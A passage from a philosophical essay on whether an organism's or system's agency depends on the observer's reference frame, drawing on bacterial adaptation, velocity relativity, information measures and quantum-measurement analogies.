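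Horibe and Suzuki also require a gap between how the system works and any observer's model of it. *E. coli* shuts down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, which prepares it for a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual order of events, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. No fixed model of the bacterium would have captured that change. Taken literally, though, the requirement would make bacteria lesser agents as biologists' models improved. Horibe and Suzuki answer that even a perfect model would not remove the distinction, which depends on whether the system generated its own constraints or a designer imposed them. The gap then adds little, and the account again depends on self-maintenance.

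They acknowledge that their measures are still evaluations made from outside. Their account also starts from the detailed states of a given system, so it may help explain which differences matter to a cell, but not which molecules belong to it.

### Velocity and convenience

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where this kind of relativity is usually harmless. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Everyone who measures from the ground gets 105, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other.

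The two figures for the person with the stick are related in much the same way. Both 0.53 bits and 1 bit are correct, and the stick's reliability accounts for the difference. In general, moving the boundary outwards along a chain of causes, here from the hand to the tip of the stick, can raise the capacity to affect the ball but never lower it.

Such comparisons can also show that some boundaries are better than others. The hand can send 0.53 bits to the tip of the stick, but the child under the street lamp has no influence on the timer that controls the lamp. This is a reason to count the stick as an extension of the person using it, but not to count the timer as an extension of the child.

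Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, describes a similar division of labour for causes in general. Interventionists have to decide how detailed their variables are before they can identify causes, and how agents divide the world into causes and effects reflects their own limitations. But the structure of possibilities they are dividing is "frame-invariant". On this view, once an observer has chosen the variables, the causal relations among them do not depend on the observer.

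Facts can be definite within a frame even if nothing connects that frame to others. Adlam (2025), in *Wigner's Frame*, considers a view of quantum measurement on which each observer's result relative to her own axes is an absolute fact, although there may be no fact about the angle between her axes and someone else's. Similarly, there could be definite answers about an animal's agency and about its cells' agency without any rule for deriving one from the other.

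Relativity is a bigger problem when the frame depends on what an observer knows or wants. Abel and colleagues mention a possible rule, inspired by Dennett, of choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. A chess program would then be an agent to its opponent, who can predict it only by assuming it wants to win, but perhaps not to someone with the time to trace every instruction. Specifying who is predicting and with what resources makes the answer definite again, but the answer then describes a relation between the program and a predictor. Worse, someone who wanted to disown an act could move the boundary until the act fell outside it.

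Some facts relevant to agency do not depend on how one describes the system, just as whether two trains collide does not depend on the reference frame. If the person with the stick had moved her hand the other way, the ball would probably have gone the other way too, wherever one draws the boundary around her. A rock would roll down the hill even if rolling had very different consequences, whatever goal one attributes to it. A protocell without enough food will fall apart, whoever describes it.
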